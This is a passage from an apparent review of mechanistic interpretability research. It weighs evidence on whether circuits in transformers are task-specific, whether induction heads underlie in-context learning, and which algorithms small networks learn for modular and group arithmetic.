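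A component that has a real effect on two tasks may do so only because the tasks share an answer format. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) found that heads selected on symbolic prompts also influenced the answers to natural-language prompts. Both tasks end in "yes" or "no", so the experiment can't distinguish heads that combine the evidence from heads that prepare the answer. Three of Li and Subramani's six tasks are multiple-choice questions, so any overlap among those three is ambiguous in the same way.

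### When the method matters more than the task

EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task have an overlap of 0.23, less than half the average of 0.56 between EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks. Changing the discovery method therefore changes the circuit more than changing the task, for example from addition to science questions. RelP circuits for different tasks overlap less than the EAP-IG ones, but still substantially.

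Part of the high overlap under EAP-IG follows from the size of the circuits. A circuit with 10% of Gemma 2 2B's components has 24 of them, and the model has 26 MLP blocks. EAP-IG scores these blocks so highly that they make up 93.5% of the circuits in the base model and 98.5% in the instruction-tuned one. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 must share at least 22, whatever the tasks. In the Gemma models, any two EAP-IG circuits have more than three-quarters of their components in common, compared with less than half in Llama and Qwen.

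Specificity is also low in the Llama and Qwen models, whose EAP-IG gaps lie between −0.6 and 2.7 points. RelP's average gap is 5.4 points, but almost all of it comes from the two Gemma models, which have gaps of 13.1 and 13.7, while the other three have gaps of about one point or less. So whether Gemma's circuits are somewhat specific or not specific at all depends on the method. The RelP circuits of heads and MLP blocks also did little more damage than random sets, with a necessity of 0.11. Their high consistency therefore shows that RelP keeps selecting the same components, but not that those components matter much.

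RelP treats every attention pattern as fixed when it works backwards from the answer, so it gives a head no credit for changing where a later head attends, which is how the inhibition heads in the name circuit work. EAP-IG does count such effects, which may explain some of the disagreement. A researcher who used only RelP could miss the part of a circuit that determines where information goes.

### General-purpose heads as a finding about routing

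Low specificity may reflect how transformers work rather than a failure of circuit discovery. Li and Subramani consider this explanation. Training may favour general operations, such as finding a relevant word and copying it, because a model can apply them to new inputs. If so, a head that appears in six circuits is more interesting than one that appears in only one, because it supports a claim about routing that covers six tasks.

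The reply is reasonable, but it changes what the researcher has to show. Finding a head in six circuits is evidence that the model needs it for all six tasks. To call it a general routing mechanism, the researcher also has to know what information it moves and whether it does the same thing in each task.

Li and Subramani examined the shared heads only in Llama-3.2-3B. All six of the model's EAP-IG circuits contain the same 17 components, of which 14 are MLP blocks and three are attention heads. The researchers ran 16 prompts from each task and recorded where each of these heads attends from the last position.

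Head 4.10 gives 76% of its attention to the marker at the beginning of the text and under 10% to the body of the prompt. Li and Subramani identify it as an attention sink, a head that places most of its attention on the first token regardless of the content. Head 15.18 gives 74% of its attention to the body of the prompt, a larger share than 99.9% of the model's heads. It often attends to the words that matter for the task, giving 34% of its attention to the digits in the addition task, 47% to the true and false values in Boolean logic, and 47% to the names in the name task. Head 9.21 divides its attention between the opening marker and the prompt, and in the three multiple-choice tasks it attends to the answer labels more than about 90% of heads do.

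Head 15.18 is the best candidate for a general-purpose routing head. The evidence so far is its attention pattern and its membership in the six circuits. The pattern doesn't show what the head copies, which could be the identity of a name in one task and the position of a digit in another. The main ablations removed whole circuits, so they don't isolate the head's effect. The case study also relies on EAP-IG, and RelP might have produced a different list of shared heads.

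The study's broader results provide only limited evidence about attention heads. The ablations removed a circuit's heads and MLP blocks together, so any lack of specificity could come mainly from the MLP blocks. The neuron circuits contain no attention heads, so their higher specificity is evidence about the processing at each token position. The study did not test whether the routes between positions are equally specific.

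For this reason, the results don't overturn the finding in GPT-2 Medium, which concerned heads. They do weaken the inference from 78% overlap to a shared algorithm, because two circuits can share many components without using the same algorithm. The intervention on the inhibition heads is better evidence for shared routing, although it covers only one connection in one model and two tasks.

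## Induction heads: from copying to in-context learning

Researchers know much more about induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, than about head 15.18 in Llama-3.2-3B. They have made three claims about induction heads, from narrowest to broadest: many transformers contain them, models rely on them to copy repeated sequences, and the heads cause most in-context learning. In-context learning is a model's use of earlier text in the prompt to make better predictions without changing its weights.

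### How two heads continue a sequence

If token A is followed by token B early in a text and A occurs again later, a model with induction heads tends to predict B. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) attribute this to two kinds of head that also occur in the name circuit, a previous-token head and, in a later layer, an induction head. At B's position, the previous-token head writes A's identity into the residual stream. When A occurs again, the induction head's query matches this information in the key at B's position, so the head attends to B and raises B's logit.

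This works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in training. It normally takes two layers, because in a one-layer model the key at B's position contains no information about A.

Olsson and colleagues also saw evidence of a different mechanism in GPT-2, in which an earlier head at the second A attends to the first A and copies its position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends to the token there. The resulting attention pattern is the same even though the information takes a different route.

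Researchers therefore usually identify induction heads by their behaviour. Olsson and colleagues require two properties on repeated random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence (prefix matching), and it must raise that token's logit (copying). In the version of the first test that Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, use, a sequence of 50 random tokens occurs twice. A head's induction score is

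S = (1/50) Σ A(r′ᵢ → rᵢ₊₁)

where A is the attention from token i in the second copy to the token after its first occurrence. A score near 1 means that the head attends almost entirely to the token that would come next if the sequence repeated. The score measures only where the head attends, and a high score in two models is weak evidence that both use the same pair of heads to get there.

### Finding the heads and testing whether they copy

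Olsson and colleagues examined 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters and found induction heads in all the standard models with more than one layer. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), induction scores for eight small open models range from 0.87 to 0.98, compared with about 0.01 for a random head. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, considers induction heads promising candidates for a finding that carries over between models. They form at similar points in training and at similar relative depths, and they perform an operation useful for predicting the next token.

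A model that can copy in another way forms fewer induction heads. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary models of 1.7 billion parameters with models that have a built-in copying head. In one test, the ordinary models had 13 to 15 induction heads and the modified models had four, but the modified models copied better. The first claim therefore applies to standard transformers trained on ordinary text, not to every network with attention heads.

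Researchers ablate induction heads to test whether models rely on them. The effect of removing one head varies by model. In *Reading Without a Reader*, zero-ablating the top induction head reduced performance on a copying task significantly more than ablating random heads in OPT-125M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, but the effect was weak or not significant in the GPT-2 models. One head may matter little if others do the same job. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ablating all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on artificial token sequences that they had to learn from the prompt. A model with 3 billion parameters did only somewhat better than chance. Ablating the same number of other heads did little harm.

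These results support the copying claim for arbitrary tokens, where the model has no other information about what comes next. They don't show that attention heads do the copying alone. In *Reading Without a Reader*, ablating the MLP block in the same layer did about as much damage as ablating the head, or more.

### The case for a general mechanism

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads, including versions that match similar tokens as well as identical ones, might be the mechanism for most in-context learning in large transformers. They called their evidence preliminary and indirect.

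"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measures in-context learning as a model's loss on the 50th token of a text minus its loss on the 500th, where loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token. Early in training, this difference was under 0.15 nats (natural-log units). It then rose abruptly to about 0.4 nats, which means the correct token's probability was typically about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50.

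Induction heads formed during the same short period in which in-context learning improved, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. One-layer models had no induction heads and little in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues tested this connection by changing the architecture so that each head could mix each position's key with the previous position's key. This allowed a single layer to perform induction, and one-layer models gained the in-context learning they had lacked. Two-layer models gained it earlier than usual.

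*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* also reports ablations for small models. In models without MLP blocks, removing induction heads eliminated almost all of the measured in-context learning. The paper has no ablations for its largest models and relies partly on examples there. These include three heads in a 13-billion-parameter model that passed both tests on random tokens. One also copied text literally, another attended to the matching words in translated sentences, and a third classified phrases such as "purple frog" by the pattern they followed, giving about 65% of its attention to earlier phrases of the right kind.

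Olsson and colleagues also argued, on more theoretical grounds, that the matching operation could work on abstract features as easily as on token identities, and that the measurements changed smoothly from small models to large ones. They graded the combined evidence according to how large the claim was and what kind of model it covered.

| Claim about induction heads | Small models without MLP blocks | Small models with MLP blocks | Large models |
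|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

This is an early example of a scoped claim in circuit research. Later accounts often dropped the grading of the evidence and treated induction heads as the established cause of in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues had also identified a serious alternative, that models might learn a general ability to combine heads across layers at this point in training. That ability would produce induction heads and other useful circuits at the same time, so induction heads could appear alongside in-context learning without causing it.

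One of their results also raised doubts about the measure. After the abrupt rise, in-context learning stayed at about 0.4 nats in every model, from two layers to 13 billion parameters. Larger models make better predictions, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, so comparing positions 50 and 500 misses it.

### Function-vector heads and few-shot learning

In-context learning has a second common meaning, few-shot learning, in which a prompt gives several solved examples of a task and the model has to solve a new one. For example, after "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the model should answer "Cairo". The answer isn't in the prompt, so the model can't produce it by copying a token.

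Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector (FV) heads, whose outputs carry information about which task the examples demonstrate. To find FV heads, they averaged each head's output over normal prompts for a task, then inserted that average into prompts with shuffled answers, from which the model could not work out the task. A head's FV score is how much this raises the probability of the correct answer.

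The study covered 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. It used 26 tasks to score the heads and 19 others to test the effect of ablating them, with ten solved examples in each prompt. The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector (FV) score did not overlap in seven models, and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five. The two scores were still related, since in most models FV heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high on the FV score.

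Yin and Steinhardt mean-ablated between 1% and 20% of each model's heads. Removing FV heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads, which did more harm than removing random heads. They then repeated the test but spared any head that also ranked in the top 2% for the other type. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now did about as much harm as removing random ones, while removing FV heads still caused a large drop. The gap between the two types widened with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model they had similar effects, which Yin and Steinhardt take as evidence against strong versions of universality.

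The comparison somewhat favours FV heads, because researchers choose them for their causal effect on few-shot answers and then test the same kind of effect on other tasks, whereas they choose induction heads for an attention pattern on random tokens. In the seven models without overlap, ablating induction heads while sparing the top FV heads differs from ablating induction heads alone only when more than the top 2% are removed. Even so, the result rules out a simple version of the broadest claim, because the larger models kept most of their few-shot ability without many of their induction heads.

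The ranking reversed when Yin and Steinhardt measured the difference in loss between positions 50 and 500. In models with more than 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads changed this difference more than ablating FV heads did, though the gap narrowed in larger models. Some of the apparent conflict with Olsson and colleagues therefore comes from using "in-context learning" to mean two different abilities.

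### Whether induction has to come first

The two types of head could still be connected through training. In seven Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and FV heads at around step 16,000. Many FV heads started with high induction scores, which fell as their FV scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the other direction, and they suggest that induction may be a step towards learning the FV mechanism. They also consider whether FV heads might combine induction with something else, but this fits poorly with the damage from ablating FV heads that have low induction scores.

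If copying by induction is a stepping stone to in-context learning, models should have difficulty learning in context without it. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by changing the training of a model with a billion parameters. Whenever a pair of adjacent tokens repeated an earlier pair, they left the second token out of the training loss. The model still received those tokens as input, but predicting them by induction did not reduce its loss. This removed 31.7% of the tokens from the loss.

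| Test | Ordinary training | Training without credit for copying |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating random tokens, at step 5,000 | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Few-shot tasks, standard prompts, at the end | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Few-shot tasks, correct answer absent from the examples, at the end | 15.1% | 22.1% |

Leaving out the same number of tokens at random barely affected copying, so the drop came from the choice of tokens. The altered model formed fewer and weaker induction heads, and it never showed the abrupt change in loss. Across 34 few-shot tasks that require a new answer, it did about as well as the ordinary model. It did better when the examples didn't contain the correct answer, probably because the ordinary model tended to copy wrong answers from them. FV heads formed in the altered model too.

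The main results come from one training run of each kind, and accuracy was low in both. Copying also persisted, though accuracy on random sequences at the end of training was 66% lower than in the ordinary model. A few weak induction heads might be enough to help FV heads form, so the experiment is evidence against a strong dependence on induction heads but does not rule out a weak one.

Şahin and colleagues also explain that the loss measure, when averaged over all tokens, mostly reflects copying, because natural text is full of repeated names and phrases. Over training, the measure rose sharply in the ordinary model and got worse in the altered one, even though the two had similar few-shot ability. When they counted only tokens that induction could not predict, the sharp rise disappeared and the two models no longer differed reliably.

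Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried the opposite intervention by adding short repeated sequences of random tokens to the training text. They trained models with 130 million to 1 billion parameters, keeping the computing budget the same. The added sequences increased induction-head activity but didn't consistently improve few-shot performance. Across 14 standard benchmarks, the best billion-parameter model trained with the added sequences scored 24.3, compared with 24.2 for ordinary training.

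Ablating the top 2% of induction heads in each layer reduced in-context learning more than ablating random heads, and the relative drop was largest in the ordinary models, which is a reason not to dismiss induction heads. But Yin and Steinhardt saw a similar effect before they excluded heads with high FV scores from the ablation, so some of the damage may come from heads that act as both induction heads and FV heads.

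### Copying tokens and copying words

The broadest claim always included inexact matching, so evidence about literal copying cannot refute it. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy whole words, such as "waxwing", which consists of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". They built prompts in which a random sequence followed by such a word appeared twice, then replaced the first half with other tokens to remove the information needed to copy the word. Next, they restored one head's original output at the token just before the repeated "w". If this raised the probability of "ax", two tokens ahead, the head was probably carrying the whole word.

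These are called concept induction heads, and the ones that copy the next random token are called token induction heads. The two groups overlap little. When the model is about to copy "windowpane", token heads attend to the word's first token and concept heads attend to its last, where models usually store information about the whole word.

In Llama-2-7B, ablating token heads stopped the model from copying nonsense but left translation intact. Ablating concept heads made the model worse at translating and at giving synonyms and antonyms, but not at literal copying. Neither ablation prevented the model from copying lists of English words, since either set of heads is enough for that. With 32 token heads ablated, the model paraphrased a sentence it was asked to repeat. Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B gave similar results, but in Pythia-6.9B the effects of ablating token heads were less clear.

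Patching also distinguished concept heads from FV heads. Patching the concept heads' outputs from a Spanish-to-Italian translation prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt made the model produce the Spanish word's meaning in Chinese. In a similar test, patching the FV heads' outputs changed the output language but kept the meaning. The division isn't complete, because in both Llama models the top concept head is also the top FV head.

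These findings partly support Olsson and colleagues' idea that attention heads can match and copy abstract content, but they weaken the argument that the heads that copy random tokens also do this. Counting concept heads as induction heads would bring the broadest claim closer to the truth, but the claim would then cover more kinds of circuits.

### The same architecture with different training data

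Large models are hard to analyse completely. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) instead studies two-layer transformers trained on sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and its own table of transition probabilities. The researchers varied K, the number of different chains in the training data.

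A network can predict such a sequence in two ways. The first is to estimate the transition probabilities from the prompt by finding earlier occurrences of the current state and averaging what followed them. This is a statistical version of induction, and it works on chains the network has never seen. The second is to recognise which training chain produced the sequence and use the probabilities it has memorised for that chain.

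The second method uses a circuit that Gibson and colleagues call a task recognition head. The first layer turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector λ. The second attention layer, instead of searching for matches, averages these vectors over the sequence:

φ = (1/n) Σ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ)

The last MLP block combines the task vector φ with the current state to predict the next state. Replacing φ with the vector from another chain's sequence made the network predict according to that chain.

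The circuit the network learned depended on K, the number of chains it was trained on. With fewer than about 94 chains, it memorised them. With more, it formed an induction head, but if there were fewer than roughly 7,000 chains, it later switched to memorising if training continued long enough. The 7,000 figure is an extrapolation. Near the lower threshold, the outcome depended on the starting weights. Of 64 networks trained on the same 94 chains, some formed an induction head quickly and others had not done so after 50,000 training steps.

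Gibson and colleagues attribute the lower threshold to a race between the two circuits. Slowing the learning of the induction circuit roughly doubled the threshold, and speeding up memorisation by giving the network the identity of each chain raised it tenfold.

The two circuits resemble the induction and FV mechanisms in language models, and they appear between the thresholds in a similar order to Pythia's. This is only an analogy, because natural text does not come from a fixed list of simple chains. But the experiment does show that we can't infer that a transformer uses induction heads just from its architecture and the fact that it learns in context.

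### Which claims the evidence supports

The claim that many models have induction heads holds for standard transformers with at least two layers trained on ordinary text, if "induction head" refers to a behaviour rather than a fixed pair of heads. The claim about copying holds for arbitrary repeated tokens, but it must be qualified for meaningful words because concept heads provide another way to copy them.

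The claim that induction heads cause most in-context learning does not hold in general. It holds for Olsson and colleagues' small attention-only models when in-context learning is measured as the drop in loss later in the text. In larger models, induction heads contribute to that drop, but nobody has established that they cause most of it. For few-shot tasks that require a new answer, the results from ablations and altered training are both evidence against the claim.

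## Group arithmetic: one trained network and many

In the Markov-chain experiment of Gibson and colleagues, networks trained on the same data could form different circuits because they started from different weights. To find out which parts of a circuit vary between networks, researchers need a task whose possible circuits they can list, so that they can check many networks against the list. Arithmetic on a small set of elements comes closest, because the networks are tiny, researchers can test every possible input, and mathematicians have studied the task for centuries.

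### Adding on a clock

Modular addition wraps around at a fixed number, the modulus. On a clock, where the modulus is 12, 10 + 3 = 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon memorised these pairs, but it took about 10,000 passes through the data to get nearly all the other pairs right. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

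The trained network places each number on a circle and adds the angles. For a number a, its embedding contains cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k is the frequency, which determines how far apart neighbouring numbers are on the circle. The attention and MLP layers then combine the two inputs with the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and its counterpart for the sine. Finally, the output matrices give each candidate answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

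On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, each hour is 30°. The sum 10 + 3 becomes 300° + 90° = 390°, which is the same angle as 30°, or 1 o'clock. The answer 1 scores cos 0° = 1, but its neighbour 2 scores cos 30° = 0.87, so the margin is small. With k = 5, each hour is 150° and the answer 2 scores only −0.87. Adding the scores from both frequencies gives a total of 2 for the right answer and 0 for its neighbour. The next-highest total is now 1, for the answers 3 and 11.

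Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). A formula using only waves at these frequencies explained 95% of the variance in the logits, and replacing the logits with the formula reduced the test loss. Ablating the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while ablating all the others slightly improved it. This evidence is much more complete than the evidence for the name circuit in GPT-2 small. Nanda and colleagues also report broadly consistent results for networks with other depths, prime moduli and amounts of training data.

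### From clocks to groups

A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements to get an element of the set. The result of a longer combination must not depend on how it is bracketed. One element must leave all others unchanged, as zero does in addition, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. The numbers on a clock form a group under clock addition, and groups of this kind are called cyclic. Another example is S₅, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other, and the order can matter.

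Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, generalised the clock algorithm to every finite group. Their version replaces angles with matrices. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements, or ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). According to their account, the embeddings store ρ(a) and ρ(b), the MLP layer multiplies them, and the output matrix gives each candidate c the score

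tr(ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹))

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the entries on the diagonal. If c is the right answer, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For clock addition, ρ(a) is the 2 × 2 matrix that rotates by the angle wa, and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)). This is twice the score in Nanda and colleagues' algorithm, so each frequency corresponds to one representation.

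Every finite group has a fixed list of irreducible representations, which do not break down into smaller ones. S₅ has six besides the trivial one, which treats all elements alike. The simplest of the six is the sign representation, which assigns 1 to rearrangements made of an even number of swaps and −1 to those made of an odd number. Under the account given by Chughtai and colleagues, a network could use any of the six or a combination of them, so they had a complete list of possible circuits.

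### What recurred and what varied

They trained networks on seven groups: two cyclic groups, the symmetries of two regular polygons, the rearrangements of five objects (S₅) and of six (S₆), and the even rearrangements of five. For each group they trained four MLP networks without attention and four one-layer transformers, for a total of 56 networks. They also trained 50 MLP networks on S₅ that differed only in their random seed.

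The general algorithm fitted all seven groups and both architectures. In every combination of group and architecture, the representations a network used explained, on average, at least 93% of the variance in its embedding and output matrices. The evidence for the multiplication step is less direct. In the MLP activations, ρ(a) and ρ(b) separately explained most of the variance, and the product ρ(ab) explained only 8% to 17%. But the S₅ network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely depended on the product. Removing it for one representation raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, compared with 4.8 for random guessing.

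The representations a network used varied with the seed. The closely studied S₅ network used two of the six, as did most of the 50 others, and some used more. Five of the six appeared at least once across those 50 networks. The order in which representations formed during training also varied. Transformers consistently used fewer representations than MLP networks.

Simplicity only loosely predicted which representations the networks learned. The one-dimensional sign representation usually formed first, but some networks learned five-dimensional representations when four-dimensional ones would have been enough. Networks also learned one of the two four-dimensional representations more often, although the other performed better for the same total size of weights.

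Chughtai and colleagues therefore split the universality hypothesis into two forms. In the strong form, similarly trained networks learn the same features and circuits. In the weak form, they share only common principles, which each network implements in a somewhat arbitrary way. Chughtai and colleagues found evidence for the weak form and against the strong one. They concluded that reverse-engineering one network was not enough to understand how networks perform the task, because studying only their first S₅ network would have revealed just two of the possible circuits. Even that conclusion assumes that their general algorithm is correct, and two later studies question that assumption.

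### A second algorithm for the same sum

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add modulo 59 and found two algorithms that use the circle. They call Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the Clock. The Clock has to multiply functions of the two inputs. Attention can do this because it multiplies one token's values by weights that depend on another token.

The other algorithm, the Pizza, takes the average of the two points instead. The midpoint lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre whose direction depends only on a + b. The network determines the midpoint's line, which is like finding its slice of a pizza. This requires an absolute value but no multiplication, and two ReLU neurons (which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise) can easily compute an absolute value.

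The Pizza's score for a candidate answer is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which shrinks as the two numbers move towards opposite sides of the circle. The second is the Clock's score. On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, the correct answers would score as follows.

| Sum | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 = 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
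| 8 + 2 = 10 | 1 | 0 |

The Pizza can't compute the last sum with this circle, because 8 and 2 are opposite each other and their midpoint is the centre. Using several circles helps. With k = 5, for example, the score for 10 + 3 rises to 0.97. In one of Zhong and colleagues' Pizza networks, a single circle gave 32.8% accuracy and six gave 100%.

The researchers could also tell the two algorithms apart by the difference in scores. When they isolated individual circles in this network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits and the Clock formula about 75%.

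To find out what determines the choice, Zhong and colleagues mixed each learned attention pattern with a constant one in varying proportions. Networks with mostly learned attention used the Clock, and those with mostly constant attention used the Pizza. The change was sharp, and wider networks needed more learned attention to use the Clock. They think this is because extra width makes the linear layers more capable but improves attention less. They also think a network between the Clock and Pizza regimes could use some circles as Clocks and others as Pizzas.

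So two researchers, one reverse-engineering a standard transformer and the other a network with constant attention, could each give a correct account of their own network that fails for the other's, even though both networks add perfectly. Chughtai and colleagues' MLP networks have no attention, so some of those trained on cyclic groups may have used something like the Pizza algorithm. Their tests checked whether the product was present in the MLP activations, which doesn't establish how the network computed it.

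The two algorithms do not cover every network either. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers in the study, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, had embeddings that formed clean circles. Zhong and colleagues used a strict cut-off for circularity, so the others may include imperfect Clocks and Pizzas. But some had embeddings along a line or a three-dimensional curve, which the study did not explain.

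### A different explanation of the same networks

The disagreement over S₅ is more fundamental, because both teams studied the same kind of network. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) reproduced Chughtai and colleagues' MLP set-up, trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆, and concluded that the networks do not multiply matrices.

In their account, neurons sort rearrangements into cosets. A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group, such as the rearrangements that leave the first object in place. Combining each member of a subgroup with the same element of the larger group gives a coset, such as the rearrangements that move the first object to fifth place.

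Suppose a neuron tests whether two rearrangements, applied in sequence, move object 1 to place 5. The first moves object 1 to an intermediate place, and the second must then move whatever is in that place to place 5. The neuron assigns each of the five possible intermediate places a number (4, 2, 0, −2 or −4), with the opposite sign for the second rearrangement. If the first rearrangement puts object 1 in the place from which the second fills place 5, the numbers cancel and the neuron does not fire. If the neuron fires, object 1 must have gone somewhere else. Twenty-five such tests, one for each object and place, completely identify a rearrangement of five objects.

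The neurons fit this description closely. In over 99% of them, activations varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than they did overall, and in most, the variation within cosets was practically zero. Removing all the neurons that failed this test did not change accuracy in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks.

Stander and colleagues argue that most of Chughtai and colleagues' evidence fits a coset explanation equally well. If a network scores each candidate by how many cosets the candidate shares with the right answer, the scores will correlate with the traces even though the network never computes a trace. Ablating the directions associated with a representation will also damage a coset circuit. Stander and colleagues also looked for stored matrices and matrix multiplication, but found them only for the sign representation, where each matrix is a single number.

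They then ran interventions to test specific predictions of the coset account. Only whether the two numbers cancel should matter, so reversing both signs should preserve accuracy and reversing one should destroy it. Accuracy was 100% with both signs reversed and 0% with one reversed. A ReLU neuron also misses half of the mismatches, because it outputs zero whenever the sum is negative. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value should therefore help, and it reduced the average loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. This improvement, which the matrix account gives no reason to expect, is strong evidence for cosets in these MLP networks, but Stander and colleagues did not test transformers or Chughtai and colleagues' other five groups.

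The dispute also affects how much the networks appear to vary. For the subgroup that corresponds to the symmetries of a pentagon, the coset neurons line up with one of two representations, depending on the training run. Chughtai and colleagues' method would classify these as two different circuits, while Stander and colleagues say the behaviour is identical. Some of the variation between the 50 networks may therefore come from comparing them by representation.

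### Looking for a common description

Later researchers have tried to unify these results. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) propose an account based on what they call a ρ-set circuit. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) start from cosets and argue that Clocks and Pizzas are two versions of a single, more abstract algorithm.

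Their explanation is modeled on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. On a 12-hour clock, the answer to 10 + 3 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, so it must be 1, 4, 7 or 10. It also leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, so it must be 1, 5 or 9. Both sets are cosets, and the answer is 1 because only 1 is in both.

This doesn't work directly for a prime modulus such as 59 or 113, which has no smaller factors to divide by. McCracken and colleagues therefore define an approximate coset as the set of numbers within a few steps of a given number, where every step has the same length around the circle. A neuron with one frequency fires on such a set. Each frequency narrows the answer to several candidates, and combining enough frequencies leaves only the correct one.

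They prove that the number of frequencies needed for a good margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Their formula assumes equally strong waves with randomly chosen frequencies. For a modulus of 113, the formula implies that six frequencies, one more than Nanda and colleagues' network used, give at least a 90% chance that the right answer beats every rival by more than a tenth of its own score.

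The experiments covered MLP networks and transformers with one to four layers, including the architectures that produce Clocks and Pizzas. Simple waves fitted most first-layer neurons in all of them. When McCracken and colleagues replaced neurons with fitted waves, most networks stayed accurate, although the deeper layers of transformers needed a more complicated formula. Networks trained with a modulus of 66, which is not prime, tended to learn frequencies that give exact cosets.

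The number of frequencies still depended on the architecture. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) describes a simple network that uses a complete set of frequencies. McCracken and colleagues also found a complete set in MLP networks with one hidden layer and fixed input codes. Adding a second layer or trainable embeddings reduced the number to a handful, and they don't know why.

The case for extending the account from addition to all groups is weaker. McCracken and colleagues note that exact cosets, which Stander and colleagues found for rearrangements, are a special case of approximate ones. But they did not train networks on any groups between the extremes of addition and rearrangements, and they present universality across groups as a conjecture.

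Even for modular addition, whether trained networks share a mechanism depends on the level of description. Most of the networks combine several waves that agree only on the right answer. Whether a network multiplies (a Clock) or averages (a Pizza) depends on its attention and width. The frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 are specific to one trained network. These levels support different predictions. The abstract algorithm is enough to predict roughly how many frequencies a new network will use. Predicting which sums have the narrowest margins requires knowing whether the network uses a Clock or a Pizza, and disabling addition requires knowing its particular frequencies.

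### The same routes in three networks

These studies provide little evidence about information routing, because each input is just two elements and many of the networks have no attention. *Represented Is Not Computed* (Darade and Thorat, 2026) uses an arithmetic task in which a transformer has to combine information from several tokens. The prompt gives a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and the model has to give the digit at position D when N is written in base B. For example, 50 in base 8 is 62, so the digit in position 1, counting from zero on the right, is 6.

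Three ten-layer transformers trained with different seeds averaged 99.83% accuracy on new combinations of N and B. The textbook solution is to compute Bᴰ, divide N by it, round down and take the remainder after dividing by B. Linear probes, which are simple formulas fitted to a model's activations, recovered the quotient N/Bᴰ almost perfectly from the residual stream at the D token. This suggests that the model computes the quotient there and sends it to the output positions.

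Patching showed that the D token passes on the digit position and not the quotient, even though the quotient is readable there. The researchers replaced what the output positions read from the D token with the corresponding vectors from another prompt. The answer never changed when the other prompt had a different N or B, but when it had a different D, the model gave that prompt's answer 99.84% of the time.

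A search for a sparse circuit gave a similar result for the whole model. It kept 28% of the possible connections between token positions and masked the rest. In this circuit, N, B and D reach the output positions by mostly separate routes and combine there. The search selected 18 connections across the three networks, and 17 of them were in every network's circuit. To check that this did not depend on the search settings, Darade and Thorat repeated the search with nine combinations of thresholds in each network. The circuit contained all 17 shared connections in 21 of these 27 runs.

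The circuits averaged 93.40% accuracy, so about 6.6% of their answers were wrong, compared with 0.17% for the full networks. The omitted connections therefore matter on some prompts. The search also covered only attention, and the researchers have not determined how the output positions combine the three inputs to produce the digit.

The networks agree closely partly because the comparison is coarse, recording which token position sends information to which but ignoring the layer and head. When Bayat Makou and colleagues compared edges between individual components in Pythia-1.4B, only about a quarter recurred in repeated searches on a single network. The training may also have encouraged this routing. Darade and Thorat presented N, B and D in all six possible orders, so only the output positions were guaranteed to come after all three. Three networks trained this way are good evidence that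 the routes don't depend on the seed, but they can't show whether a different training procedure would produce the same ones.

### Limits of toy networks

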